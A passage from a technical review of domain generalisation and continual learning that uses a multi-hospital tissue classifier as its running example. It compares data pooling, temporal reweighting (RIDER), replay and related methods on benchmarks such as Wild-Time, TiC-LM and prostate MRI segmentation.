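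When the hospital where a model will be used is known, adding data from similar hospitals is usually safer than adding data from dissimilar ones. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths among intensive-care patients at 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 training cases from each. They measured how different two hospitals were by training a simple classifier to tell their records apart. For one hospital, a model trained only on its own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

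The measure of similarity is only a rough guide to the change in AUC between hospitals, with a correlation of −0.30. Differences in patients' age, sex and race predicted this change no better. The type of model also mattered. At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

Choosing only similar sources would defeat the purpose of collecting varied data when the target hospital is unknown. But mixing sources can also reduce robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) trained CLIP on equal amounts of data from six web sources and found it less robust on each shifted test than CLIP trained on the best single source for that test. This comparison is demanding because a developer cannot identify the best source without knowing the test conditions in advance.

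### More recent comparisons

In most recent benchmarks, training on more domains improves accuracy on new ones. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), going from one training domain to several raised the accuracy of standard training (empirical risk minimisation) on new domains from 51.3 to 59.8 per cent on kitchen videos with sound, and from 42.6 to 69.9 per cent on a motor dataset. The best specialised methods added only another 5.1 and 8.3 points respectively.

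*REVELIO* (2025), which estimates how mentally demanding a task is, compared training on one task with training on the complete dataset in 42 combinations of training and test tasks. The complete dataset was significantly better in 20 and significantly worse in two. However, the complete dataset includes the test task, so these results are weaker evidence about unseen domains.

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) trained networks on one, two, three and six domains, mixing the styles of existing domains to reach six. More domains usually narrowed the gap between training error and error on a new domain, with two exceptions among the test domains. A narrower gap does not always mean better accuracy, because it can also come from a higher training error.

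Greater robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images where an obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the training data covered more kinds of shortcut, accuracy rose on images with kinds of shortcut the models had not seen but fell on ordinary images.

Before permanently adding a new hospital's data, the operators of the tissue classifier could train one model with it and one without, then test both on data from a hospital that neither model was trained on. They would need to repeat this with several held-out hospitals, because the added data may raise accuracy at some and lower it at others.

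## Shifts over time and how much old data to keep

In the formula at the end of the hospital example, hospitals are interchangeable draws from one population. But years come in order, and neighbouring years tend to be alike. The fourth premise, continuity, is that future conditions resemble recorded ones, which can mean several things for the tissue classifier. Next year's images could resemble the archive as a whole, in which case the operators should pool all the years equally. They could mainly resemble this year's images, which would be a reason to give recent data more weight. Or they could continue a trend, such as a stain that gets slightly darker every year, and then the best model for next year might not fit any recorded year exactly.

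### Drift against sampling noise

In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) derived a rule called RIDER for weighting old and recent data. Training minimises a weighted average of the errors on past periods, and RIDER sets the weights. The weight on data from k periods ago is b(k), so b(1) is the weight on the newest period, and the weights add up to 1.

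One source of error is drift. Suppose cases fall into m small groups, such as images with a particular stain and type of tissue. In period t, many small, unpredictable influences multiply each group's frequency by a random factor W(t), which averages 1 in the long run. The factor for the next period is W(T + 1), but the factor in the weighted training data is Σ b(k) W(T + 1 − k). The drift error is the average squared difference between the two, divided by m because differences in separate groups partly cancel.

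The other source is sampling noise. An average over n examples has a variance proportional to 1/n, and giving it the weight b(k) multiplies that variance by b(k)². Adding the two errors and multiplying by m gives the quantity to minimise:

E[(W(T + 1) − Σ b(k) W(T + 1 − k))²] + r × Σ b(k)², where r = m/n.

The full theorem also multiplies this sum by a constant for the difficulty of the problem, which does not affect the best weights.

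Suppose there are two past periods of equal size, W has a variance of 1, and its correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.9. If the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step, it is 0.81 between periods two apart. With weight b on the newest period and 1 − b on the older one, the sum becomes

0.38 − 0.38b + 0.2b² + r × (b² + (1 − b)²),

which is lowest when

b = (0.38 + 2r) / (0.4 + 4r).

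| Noise ratio r | Best weight on newest period | Error, newest period only | Error, equal weights | Error, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With unlimited data in each period, the older period's data adds almost nothing. When sampling noise is as large as the drift, equal weights are nearly optimal and ignoring the older period increases the error substantially. Equal weights beat using the newest period alone once r exceeds 0.08. Because r is inversely proportional to the number of examples per period, the operators would move from the last row of the table to the middle one if they had ten times as many images a year. The TiC-CLIP results fit this pattern, since old data helped on future years much more in the small Flickr and Reddit collections than in the large web collection.

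### When each simple policy is best

Pooling is best when sampling noise dominates or when each year's deviation from the long-run average is unrelated to the next year's. In the second case, this year's deviation does not help predict next year's, and averaging several years removes some of it. Giving recent data extra weight helps only if changes last. In the two-period case without sampling noise, the best weight on the newest period is (1 + c)/2, where c is the correlation between neighbouring periods. This weight is 0.95 for a correlation of 0.9 but only 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5.

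Using only recent data is best when examples are plentiful and changes last a long time. Gradually reducing the weight on older data suits a mixture of lasting and temporary changes. For example, 60 per cent of each disturbance might disappear after one year and the rest fade by 10 per cent a year. With plentiful data and a long archive, the best weights would then start at 0.4 for the most recent year and halve with each earlier year, with the remaining fifth of the total weight spread evenly over the whole archive.

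The best weights also depend on how far ahead the model will be used. In the two-period example, again ignoring sampling noise, the best weight on the newest period falls from 0.95 to 0.80 if the model is meant for five years ahead instead of one. This year's peculiarities will have faded by then, so the long-run average matters more.

All of this assumes a stable long-run average to return to. Jeong and colleagues intend the rule for changes that remain after a developer has accounted for trends, seasons and identifiable breaks. The rule also assumes that the groups of cases shift independently, which they call a strong assumption. A new scanner that darkens every image at once would violate this assumption.

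### Choosing the weights from past data

The operators don't know the correlation or the noise ratio, but they can estimate good weights by treating past years as if they were the future. They could choose simple summaries of the data, such as average brightness, and find the weights on earlier years that would have best predicted each later year's summaries. Alternatively, they could mix equal weights, all weight on the newest year, and exponential decay, and choose the proportions by testing each mixture on data held back from training (cross-validation).

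Jeong and colleagues used the second approach to predict students' recorded gender from American high-school yearbook portraits, training on photographs from before 1970 and testing on later ones. They took networks that other researchers had trained with 11 different methods and retrained a model on top of each network's final representations, using the chosen weights. Accuracy rose for ten of the 11 methods and fell slightly for group DRO. It rose from 80.9 to 84.0 per cent for pooled ERM, but only from 81.9 to 82.2 per cent for sequential fine-tuning. They compared the results with those of the original networks, so some of the gain could come from retraining the final stage rather than from the weights.

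They also predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, refitting a linear model every week. The estimated weights gave lower errors than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but about the same errors as exponential decay, which is already common in finance. On average, the estimated weights also looked like exponential decay, which is a useful check on the theory.

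Sequential fine-tuning produces a similar decay in the influence of old data, even though no one sets it explicitly. *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Zeng et al., 2024) analyses a recommender system with a large initial dataset and small later updates. In its error bound, the influence of an old period shrinks by a constant factor with every update if training on each update stops early enough. Retraining on everything gives all examples equal influence, so it suffers more from drift but less from sampling noise.

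Giving older data less weight makes the model noisier, as RIDER's noise term shows. If each period has half the weight of the one after it, the squared weights add up to about one third, however long the series runs. Even after ten years, the model is then as noisy as one trained equally on three periods, while pooling all ten years equally would reduce the noise term to one tenth. Yoo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until performance starts to drop, then retraining from scratch on all the data and resuming fine-tuning. However, their argument compares upper limits on the error, and the method with the lower limit may not have the lower error.

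### Wild-Time

The *Wild-Time* benchmark (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison of these policies on real data. It covers six tasks, with 13 methods trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. Besides the yearbook portraits, the tasks were to classify land use in satellite images, predict hospital readmission and death from patient records, sort news headlines by topic, and predict the subject category of papers on the preprint server arXiv from their titles.

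The table gives accuracy, except for deaths, where it gives AUC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Pooled ERM, training years | Pooled ERM, later years | Sequential fine-tuning, later years | Best method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.3 (weight averaging) |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 54.1 (pooled ERM) |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 66.4 (EWC) |
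| Deaths in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 63.4 | 78.0 (CORAL) |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 (mixup) |
| arXiv categories | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.3 | 50.4 (EWC) |

The first column uses new examples from the training years, so the drop to the second column measures the effect of time. It does not show how common such drops are, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets on which performance fell. (Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples, and the version of CORAL here treats overlapping stretches of time as its domains.)

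No family of methods did best on every dataset. Pooled ERM beat sequential fine-tuning by ten points on satellite images but trailed it by more than four on arXiv categories. Yao and colleagues attribute the arXiv result to shifts in research topics. For example, the phrase "neural network attack" was at first common in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Sequential training favours the latest usage, while pooled training also has to fit the old one.

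Dataset size may also matter. The arXiv task has about two million examples, far more than any of the others, so a single year's data is enough for a fairly precise estimate and RIDER's rule would favour recent data. But size can't explain everything, because the two hospital tasks use the same patient records, yet sequential fine-tuning did slightly better than pooling on readmission and much worse on deaths. The result for deaths is uncertain, since pooled ERM's score had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs.

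Methods for finding invariant features mostly did no better than pooled ERM, as in the tests on unseen domains. The continual-learning penalty EWC performed about the same as plain fine-tuning on most tasks, so retaining more of what was learned from earlier years gave little consistent advantage on later ones.

### TiC-LM

Wild-Time has few periods and small networks by current standards. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with language models of one and three billion parameters. The training text comes from 114 monthly web crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month, and its remaining training was split equally among the other 113 months. With a total of 440 billion tokens, that is about 2.9 billion for each later month.

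They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between, so lower is better. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with a reference model trained on all 114 months. Regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two models' perplexities, so a regret of 0.145 means a perplexity about 16 per cent higher than the reference model's. As in an accuracy matrix, they tested each month's model on every month and averaged the results for earlier, current and future months.

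The table gives results for the larger models. Half replay splits each month's training equally between new and old text, and equal replay splits it equally among text from every month so far.

| Method | Total tokens | Regret, earlier months | Regret, current month | Regret, future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
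| Half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal replay | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retrained from scratch every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Equal replay removed almost all forgetting of earlier months but made the model worse on future ones, partly because the series is long. By the last month, less than 1 per cent of its training tokens, or about 26 million, come from new text. TiC-CLIP's web collection had only seven yearly steps, so the newest data still made up a seventh of the total at the end. Half replay avoids this problem. It keeps most of the protection against forgetting and reduces performance on future months much less than equal replay does.

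This is direct evidence that retaining old knowledge does not by itself prepare a model for future data. In the first four rows, the method with the least forgetting had the highest future regret, and the one with the most forgetting had the lowest, though they differed by only 0.019. Every method did far worse on future months than on the present, and changing how much old text to keep did little to narrow that gap.

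The result also shows a limit of the simple drift model, in which old data become more valuable at long horizons. The future months in this test are up to 11 years ahead, and new data alone still did best, probably because new subjects appear on the web and stay, so it does not return to a long-run average.

### Old data help some subjects and hurt others

Li and colleagues also tested the models on dated material from particular subjects. The table gives the regret on future material. A negative value means the model did better than the reference model.

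| Test material | New data only | Half replay | Equal replay | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| PyTorch documentation | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 | 0.196 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for it. Old crawls also contain plenty about NumPy, a library for numerical computing that dates from 1995. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, came out in 2016, so replay fills part of the training with pages from before it existed. Replay did harm for PyTorch and for programming questions on Stack Overflow, which also change quickly.

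A single replay ratio is therefore a compromise between subjects. For the tissue classifier, the shapes of tumour cells may change little over time, as mathematics does, while the appearance of stains and scanners may change faster, more like PyTorch. The operators might want to keep many old images of rare tumours but fewer from discarded scanners. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the replay ratio over time or filtering the old text to keep what is still useful, but they did not test an adaptive ratio.

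A model that forgets an old crawl can also retain facts from it. Even without replay, the models often performed best on a given month's Wikipedia text years after training on that month's crawl. Later crawls repeat many of the same facts, so new data can partly replace old data. A hospital archive has less of this repetition if a rare disease appears in only a few years of records.

### What the retrained baseline measures

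The last row of the main table represents a series of seven models, with training data ending in May 2013, January 2015, every two years after that until January 2023, and finally July 2024. For each test month, the comparison uses the most recently retrained model. For December 2022, for example, it uses the model whose data ends in January 2021. Some of the series' regret on current months therefore comes from the models being out of date. Retraining more often would reduce that regret but take more compute.

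The training budgets also differ. Li and colleagues gave each retrained model as many tokens as a continual model with a total budget of 220 billion would have seen by that date. The continual models in the table had a budget of 440 billion, so the final one was trained on twice as many tokens as the final retrained one. Half replay with a carefully decayed learning rate roughly matched the retrained series on earlier months, beat it on current and future ones, and used 2.6 times less computation in total. The comparison of total computation is fair.

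That comparison did not give both approaches the same amount of training. When the continual models were also trained on 220 billion tokens in total, half replay had a regret of 0.024 on earlier months, compared with −0.003 for the retrained series. On future months the two were close, at 0.167 and 0.163. The retrained series also did better on NumPy documentation, even against continual models trained on 440 billion tokens. The dated tests all use perplexity, because the researchers found accuracy too noisy at this scale, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference a user would notice.

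### Extrapolating a trend

If changes follow a pattern, a model could in principle prepare for conditions that do not appear in any past year's data. Researchers call this evolving domain generalisation. Unlike ordinary domain generalisation, it assumes that the domains come in order and change according to a pattern.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, prove for a linear model that, in every period, some classifier using both stable and changing features has a lower error than the best classifier using stable features alone. Invariant learning tries to discard everything that varies, which loses useful information.

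Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a stable feature averages 1 for tumours and −1 for healthy tissue, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier using only this feature misclassifies 16 per cent of images. A second, independent feature currently has the same averages and spread, and adding it cuts the error to 8 per cent. But if the second feature's averages drift to zero and the classifier does not change, the error rises to 24 per cent, and if they swap signs, the classifier does no better than guessing. The second feature is worth using only if its averages keep at least about 41 per cent of their original size, or if the operators can predict how they will change. The theorem guarantees that a better classifier exists for next year, but not that past data are enough to find it.

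Xie and colleagues propose MISTS, which trains two recurrent networks, one for features that stay the same and one for features that evolve. A penalty discourages the two from encoding the same information, and the classifier also changes from one period to the next. Earlier methods learn a transformation from each domain to the next, or use a recurrent network to predict the next model's weights from those of past models.

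Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, a paper subtitled "A Reality Check", tested simpler versions of this idea on larger models, with 70 to 770 million parameters. The tasks were to model and summarise news articles, along with four of the Wild-Time tasks. They trained each model by sequential fine-tuning and saved its weights after every period. They then tried to construct better weights for the future in three main ways:

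- average the weights from past periods
- shrink the latest weights towards zero
- extend the latest change, using w(t) + a × (w(t) − w(t − 1)), where a sets the size of the step.

They chose settings such as *a* by checking how well past weights would have predicted the present, without looking at future data. None of the methods consistently beat using the latest model. Averaging usually did worse, probably because the older weights reflected outdated conditions. Shrinking the weights helped slightly on the news tasks but not on the Wild-Time tasks. Pooled ERM, the invariant-learning methods and the continual-learning methods had no consistent advantage on the Wild-Time tasks either.

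To find out why extrapolation failed, they used future data to find the best step size for news summaries. The best size varied from month to month and was often less than 1 or even negative. A negative step moves the weights back towards the previous month.

The two-period example may explain this. For a simple estimate such as an average, giving the newest period a weight of 0.95 and the older one 0.05 is the same as taking a step of −0.05. When r is 0.1, the best step is −0.275. When changes tend to fade and each period's estimate is noisy, part of the latest change is temporary, and extending it makes the prediction worse. Extrapolation helps only if a change in one direction makes another change in the same direction likely.

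Like averaging, extrapolation needs successive weights to lie close together. Sequential fine-tuning helps keep them close and greatly improved both methods in these tests, but neither beat the latest model.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) provide a counterexample on small tables of data in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. They trained a network on millions of artificial datasets in which the relationships between variables change over time. The trained network takes a whole labelled dataset, with a date for each example, and predicts labels for later dates without further training. On 18 datasets, its average accuracy on later periods was 74.4 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the strongest alternative.

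Eight of the 18 datasets were artificial, so the advantage may differ on real data. But the result is compatible with the failures in the larger tests. Madaan and colleagues conclude that generalising to the future requires explicit assumptions about how the data change, and Helli and colleagues built such assumptions into the artificial data. The approach should work to the extent that real changes resemble the artificial ones. These experiments include no comparable collection of artificial histories for tissue images. To build one, the operators would have to decide how scanners, stains and patients are likely to change.

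### When the labelling rule has changed

Old examples do the most harm when the correct answer for the same input has changed. Suppose the two-weight model from the earlier examples learned to predict 1 for the input (1, 0), and the target then changes to −1. If replay counts the old and new examples equally, the squared error is lowest when w1 is 0. The model then predicts 0, which is wrong under both the old and new rules. Penalties on changes to the weights or outputs cause a similar problem because they also keep the model close to its old answer.

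The effect can be large, as shown by the image sequence from Ji and colleagues in which every label changes in the final period. Outdated labels outnumber current ones, so a model that always followed the majority would score zero on current labels. The table gives accuracy on the final period, averaged over 12 network designs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All periods pooled | 19% |
| Final period only | 54% |
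| Earlier periods, then fine-tuning on the final one | 61% |
| Earlier periods, then the last layer, then the whole network | 64% |
| As many images as all periods together, all with current labels | 66% |

Pooling did very badly, but the old images were still useful. The network learned from them to recognise shapes and textures, which had not changed, and then learned the new labels from the final period. Training the last layer first worked best because the change affected only the link between features and labels. When the labels changed one period earlier, pooling scored 51 per cent, since half of the training images then had current labels.

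Pooling also did well in two sequences where the labels stayed the same. It beat training on the final period alone by ten points when images gradually became redder, and by eight when new kinds of object appeared within each class. This suggests keeping chest X-rays from before 2020 for learning what lungs look like, but fine-tuning the final stage on current diagnoses.

### Repairing the replay buffer

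A continual learner with a small buffer will not discard outdated examples quickly on its own. Under reservoir sampling, an image in the buffer after 10,000 images have arrived has a 91 per cent chance of still being there after another 1,000. It takes 10,000 more images to remove half of the outdated examples. Reservoir sampling is designed to represent the whole history equally, which is unsuitable once part of that history is obsolete.

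Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, propose to repair the buffer in three steps:

1. For each class, compare how uncertain a fixed, pretrained network is about the stored examples and about new examples of the same class. A large difference between the two distributions signals a shift.
2. Delete the stored examples of every class that has shifted.
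3. Fill the empty places with new examples of those classes.

The reasoning is similar to that behind gradient projection. If old and new examples of a class pull the weights in different directions, replaying the old ones undoes some of what the model learned from the new ones. Replacing the old examples removes this conflict, and the rest of the buffer still protects against forgetting the classes that have not changed.

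In one test, a network learned ten classes of photographs in five stages, and earlier classes reappeared in altered form at the third stage. With a buffer of 5,000 images, ordinary replay ended with an average accuracy of 47.6 per cent. Repairing the buffer raised this to 73.9 per cent. Relearning the altered classes from a full set of new labelled images reached 75.3 per cent but needed far more labels. The repair did not help on a harder collection with 200 classes and a buffer of only 500 images, where accuracy was about 6 per cent with or without it.

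These experiments changed how each class looked but not its label, so they test a different problem from the chest X-rays. Deleting old examples makes sense only if the old appearance will not return. If hospital two replaces its scanner but hospital six still uses the old type, the operators would lose images that could help at hospital six.

The detector could also miss a change in the labelling rule. If two classes that the network finds equally difficult swapped names, its uncertainty about each would barely change, although every stored label for them would be wrong. Ashrafee and colleagues describe an earlier method that addresses changed labels more directly, by comparing stored examples with the centre of each class and relabelling them where necessary. This method keeps the images, but its tests involved only two labels, "like" and "dislike". When a diagnostic rule changes on a known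 date, a more reliable option is for the hospitals to ask pathologists to relabel a sample of the old images and to leave the rest out of the final stage of training.

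## Methods that combine continual learning with domain generalisation

Repairing the buffer or relabelling old images helps a model stay accurate at hospitals whose data it has trained on. The operators of the tissue classifier also want it to work at hospital six, which has sent no data. A few methods address both goals in one training procedure.

To test such a method, the operators can give the accuracy matrix an extra column for a hospital u that never supplies training data. After training stage t, they have three scores: the average of R(t, j) over earlier hospitals, R(t, t) for the current hospital, and R(t, u) for the unseen one.

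The ranking of two methods can depend on which score is used. In *Towards Synchronous Memorizability and Generalizability with Site-Modulated Diffusion Replay*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to outline the prostate in MRI scans from five sites in turn, A to E, and kept site F for testing. The table gives Dice scores, which are twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas, as a percentage. The column for past sites averages the published scores for A to D.

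| Method | Past sites | Current site | Unseen site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 71.9 | 93.2 | 84.6 |
| EWC | 90.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| FISH | 85.6 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Joint training on A to E | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |

FISH, a domain-generalisation method, favours updates that suit several domains at once. EWC does better than FISH by 4.5 points on past sites but worse by 3.2 points on the unseen one. Averaging over all six sites hides this difference, leaving the two methods only about a point apart.

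### Randomised images and meta-learning

In *Continual Adaptation of Visual Representations via Domain Randomization and Meta-learning*, Volpi, Larlus and Rogez (2020) use domain randomisation, which means altering the current domain's images at random. They change the colours and, in some tests, rotate the images or add noise. A future domain is then more likely to resemble something in the training data, so the model should forget less when it learns that domain.

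Their second method, Meta-DR, also prepares the weights for further training. Each step has three parts:

1. Apply a random alteration T to a batch of images, and calculate trial weights w′ by taking one training step from the current weights w on the altered images.
2. Take a second batch x in its original form, and measure the error on x with w, the error on x with w′, and the error on T(x) with w′.
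3. Update w to reduce L(w, x) + β × L(w′, x) + γ × L(w′, T(x)), then discard w′.

The second term is large when a step towards the altered images worsens performance on the originals, so reducing it trains the model against simulated forgetting. The third term is small when one step is enough to adapt. In a sequence of four digit collections, a network trained without the third term finished with 94.3 per cent accuracy on the first collection and 89.5 on the last. Adding the third term changed these figures to 92.0 and 91.9, which reflects the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity.

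The next table shows final accuracy on PACS, an image dataset of seven kinds of object in four styles, after training on the styles in order from left to right.

| Method | Sketches | Cartoons | Paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 73.0% | 71.4% | 78.3% | 98.8% |
| Domain randomisation | 84.3% | 75.0% | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| Meta-DR | 85.7% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| Plain replay, 100 images per style | 88.1% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 98.5% |
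| Replay and Meta-DR | 91.5% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 98.4% |
| All styles together | 93.6% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 98.8% |

Randomisation alone recovers 11 points on sketches without storing anything. But replaying 100 old images per style works better than Meta-DR on all three earlier styles, so Meta-DR is most useful where privacy rules forbid storage, or as an addition to replay.

The benefit of randomisation also depends on the order of training. Volpi and colleagues trained models on the digit collections in one order and in reverse. When photographs of house numbers came first, randomisation raised final accuracy on them from 54.0 to 72.3 per cent. When plain handwritten digits came first, it made almost no difference to final accuracy on them (83.7 and 83.4 per cent). On simulated driving scenes, randomisation helped less when the change in weather or light was mild.

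The experiments show that randomisation reduces forgetting, but all these scores are for domains the model had trained on, so they don't measure performance on unseen domains.

### Robust training within each task

Networks trained on photographs tend to rely on texture, which varies between domains more than shape does. In *The Role of Robust Generalization in Continual Learning*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2022) counter this reliance as the network learns each task. They copy every new image in the style of another image, keep the original label, and average the network's outputs for the two versions. They then train the network to bring both outputs closer to that average and to the correct label.

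The main test used 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 in the first task and ten in each of the next five. The baseline replayed 20 old images per class. Adding the method raised average accuracy from 68.3 to 69.5 per cent and reduced forgetting of the first 50 classes from 29.6 to 25.8 points. Accuracy on artistic renditions and similar shifted images rose much more, from 22.0 to 30.6 per cent.

Shi and colleagues compared strengths for the averaging term partly by their scores on the shifted test images, which could have inflated the result. The effect was probably small, because with a stronger baseline the three strengths they tried gave scores between 38.1 and 39.5 per cent on those images, compared with 26.7 per cent without the method.

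They attribute the reduced forgetting to flatter minima. If the error near the trained weights grows as k × (change in weights)², a flatter minimum has a smaller k, and halving k halves the error added by a later update of the same size. When they moved the weights in random directions, the error rose more slowly with their method. This is only indirect support, because later tasks do not change the weights in random directions.

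The study also shows that a method with a low forgetting score can still do poorly on shifted images. Of the three published methods that the researchers tried to improve, AFC forgot least, at 3.5 points, but was also the least accurate on renditions and similar shifted images, at 18.4 per cent. CCIL forgot 12.9 points and scored 25.8 per cent on the same images. This resembles OOD forgetting, but the researchers measured robustness only at the end of training, so AFC may never have been robust.

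### Replay with aligned gradients

*Learning towards Synchronous Network Memorizability and Generalizability for Continual Segmentation* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) is the work closest to the hospital problem and uses the same prostate scans. Its method stores scans from two patients per site and searches for weights at which data from different sites produce similar updates.

Let g(new) and g(old) be the gradients on the new site's scans and on the stored ones. A trial step of size s on the new data changes the error on the old data to approximately

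L(old) − s × g(old) · g(new).

As in GEM, a positive product means that the step helps the old sites too. But instead of correcting updates that conflict, this method trains the network to reduce the old sites' error *after* the trial step, which rewards agreement directly. It applies the idea twice:

1. Take a trial step on the new site and measure the error on the stored scans. This protects past sites.
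2. Pool new and stored scans, split them at random into two parts, take a trial step on one part and measure the error on the other. This imitates a move to an unseen site.

The table compares the parts in two orders, each with its own unseen site. The columns for trained sites show averages over all five of those sites, including the most recent.

| Method | A to E, trained sites | A to E, unseen site F | F to B, trained sites | F to B, unseen site A |
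|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 62.6 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Plain replay | 74.0 | 83.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| First alignment only | 81.2 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 72.3 |
| Second alignment only | 79.0 | 86.3 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 86.5 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| Both, with a more varied buffer | 83.6 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 77.4 |

In both orders, the first alignment works better on trained sites and the second works better on the unseen site. Plain replay improved performance by about ten points on trained sites but by only one to three on the unseen site. Using both alignments added another 2.6 and 4.4 points on the unseen sites.

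The last row also partly answers the question of which old data to replay. Zhang and colleagues chose patients who were typical of their own site but unlike those already stored from other sites. With a buffer of the same size, this raised the unseen score by 0.7 points in one order and 2.6 in the other.

The scores on the two unseen sites differ by 10 to 15 points for the same method. Because the order and the unseen site changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the order.

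Xu and colleagues extended the method to cases where keeping old scans is not allowed. A diffusion model generates replacements, guided by a small set of learned numbers for each past site. On prostate scans, this version scored 91.3 on past sites, 92.6 on the current site and 94.3 on the unseen site, where joint training scored 92.9. Trained on heart scans from three manufacturers' machines and tested on scans from a fourth's, it scored 87.9, while joint training scored 89.1. An earlier version without the generator scored 94.0 and 88.3 on the two unseen domains, so using artificial scans made little difference to the scores.

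The advantage over joint training is weakly supported. Site F has only 12 patients, the researchers used one training order for each organ, and joint training did better on hearts.

### CoDG-Net

*CoDG-Net* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting differently, as the accuracy a model loses on its training domain in exchange for robustness, compared with ordinary ERM on the same data. The network trains only once, with no sequence of domains.

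The method first widens the range of styles in the training scans:

1. Change the brightness and contrast of each scan along random curves.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split the result into amplitudes, which carry most of the style, and phases, which carry most of the anatomy.
3. Have a diffusion model generate new amplitudes, and recombine them with the original phases.

Two linked networks then train on the new scans. One outlines the tumour or organ, and the other is trained to restore the scan's original appearance, which should preserve knowledge of the original domain. A rule based on how each layer's features are changing determines where the two networks share information.

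The main tests use BraTS 2018, which has four types of MRI scan for each of 285 patients with brain tumours. The networks trained on one type, either T2 or T1CE, and the other three served as unseen domains. The table includes the strongest competing method in each case.

| Training scans | Method | Dice, same type | Dice, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | ERM | 84.5 | 29.7 |
| T2 | MixStyleFlow | 75.9 | 70.2 |
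| T2 | CoDG-Net | 85.3 | 72.6 |
| T1CE | ERM | 78.7 | 40.9 |
| T1CE | EGSDG | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| T1CE | CoDG-Net | 78.2 | 72.2 |

The paper reports an average of 68.1 for MixStyleFlow on unseen types, but the three individual scores average 70.2. By the paper's definition, CoDG-Net's forgetting was −0.8 points on T2 and 0.5 on T1CE, while the two competing methods lost 8.6 and 15.0. CoDG-Net's lead on unseen types is much smaller, at 2.4 and 1.2 points.

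Most of the gain on unseen scans comes from the varied images. For T2, the varied images alone raised the unseen score from 29.7 to 67.6 but lowered the score on T2 itself by 5.2 points. The linked networks recovered that loss and added five points on unseen types. On retinal photographs from four sources, with each held out in turn, CoDG-Net outperformed the next best method by less than half a point on average.

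Two details weaken the tumour results. Song and colleagues describe splitting the data by slice, so neighbouring slices of one tumour may be in both the training and test sets. They also set the rate at which the sharing rule flips at random to the value that scored best on the three "unseen" types, which suggests that those scans influenced the choice.

### New classes and unseen domains together

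Sometimes the set of classes grows too, as when a hospital network adds a new diagnosis. In *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, each group of classes arrives in a single domain, which makes the shortcut problem from pooled data extreme. On the paper's digit benchmark, the RanPAC method correctly classified 89.3 per cent of digits in the domain where it had learned them but only 1.4 per cent in the other domains. Guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent, so the lower score suggests that the model recognised the domain and chose a digit it had learned there. L2P, a simpler method, scored 44.1 per cent in the domain where it had learned the digits and 31.4 per cent in the others.

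The proposed remedy, domain transformation, breaks this link without storing images. It stores the mean and spread of each class's final features, and 16 examples of each domain's features from all layers. A small network combines these into artificial features for pairings of class and domain that never occurred, such as a 3 in the style of a domain that supplied only 7s and 8s. The output layer is then retrained on the artificial features. Over three random task sequences, adding domain transformation to a strong baseline raised accuracy on a completely unseen domain from 80.5 to 83.1 per cent for household objects and from 45.1 to 54.8 per cent for digits. The digit scores varied greatly between sequences, with standard deviations of 13.5 and 5.6 points.

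Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sample Relational Fusion*, study an easier version in which every group of classes arrives in several domains at once. Their method, CORF, has three parts:

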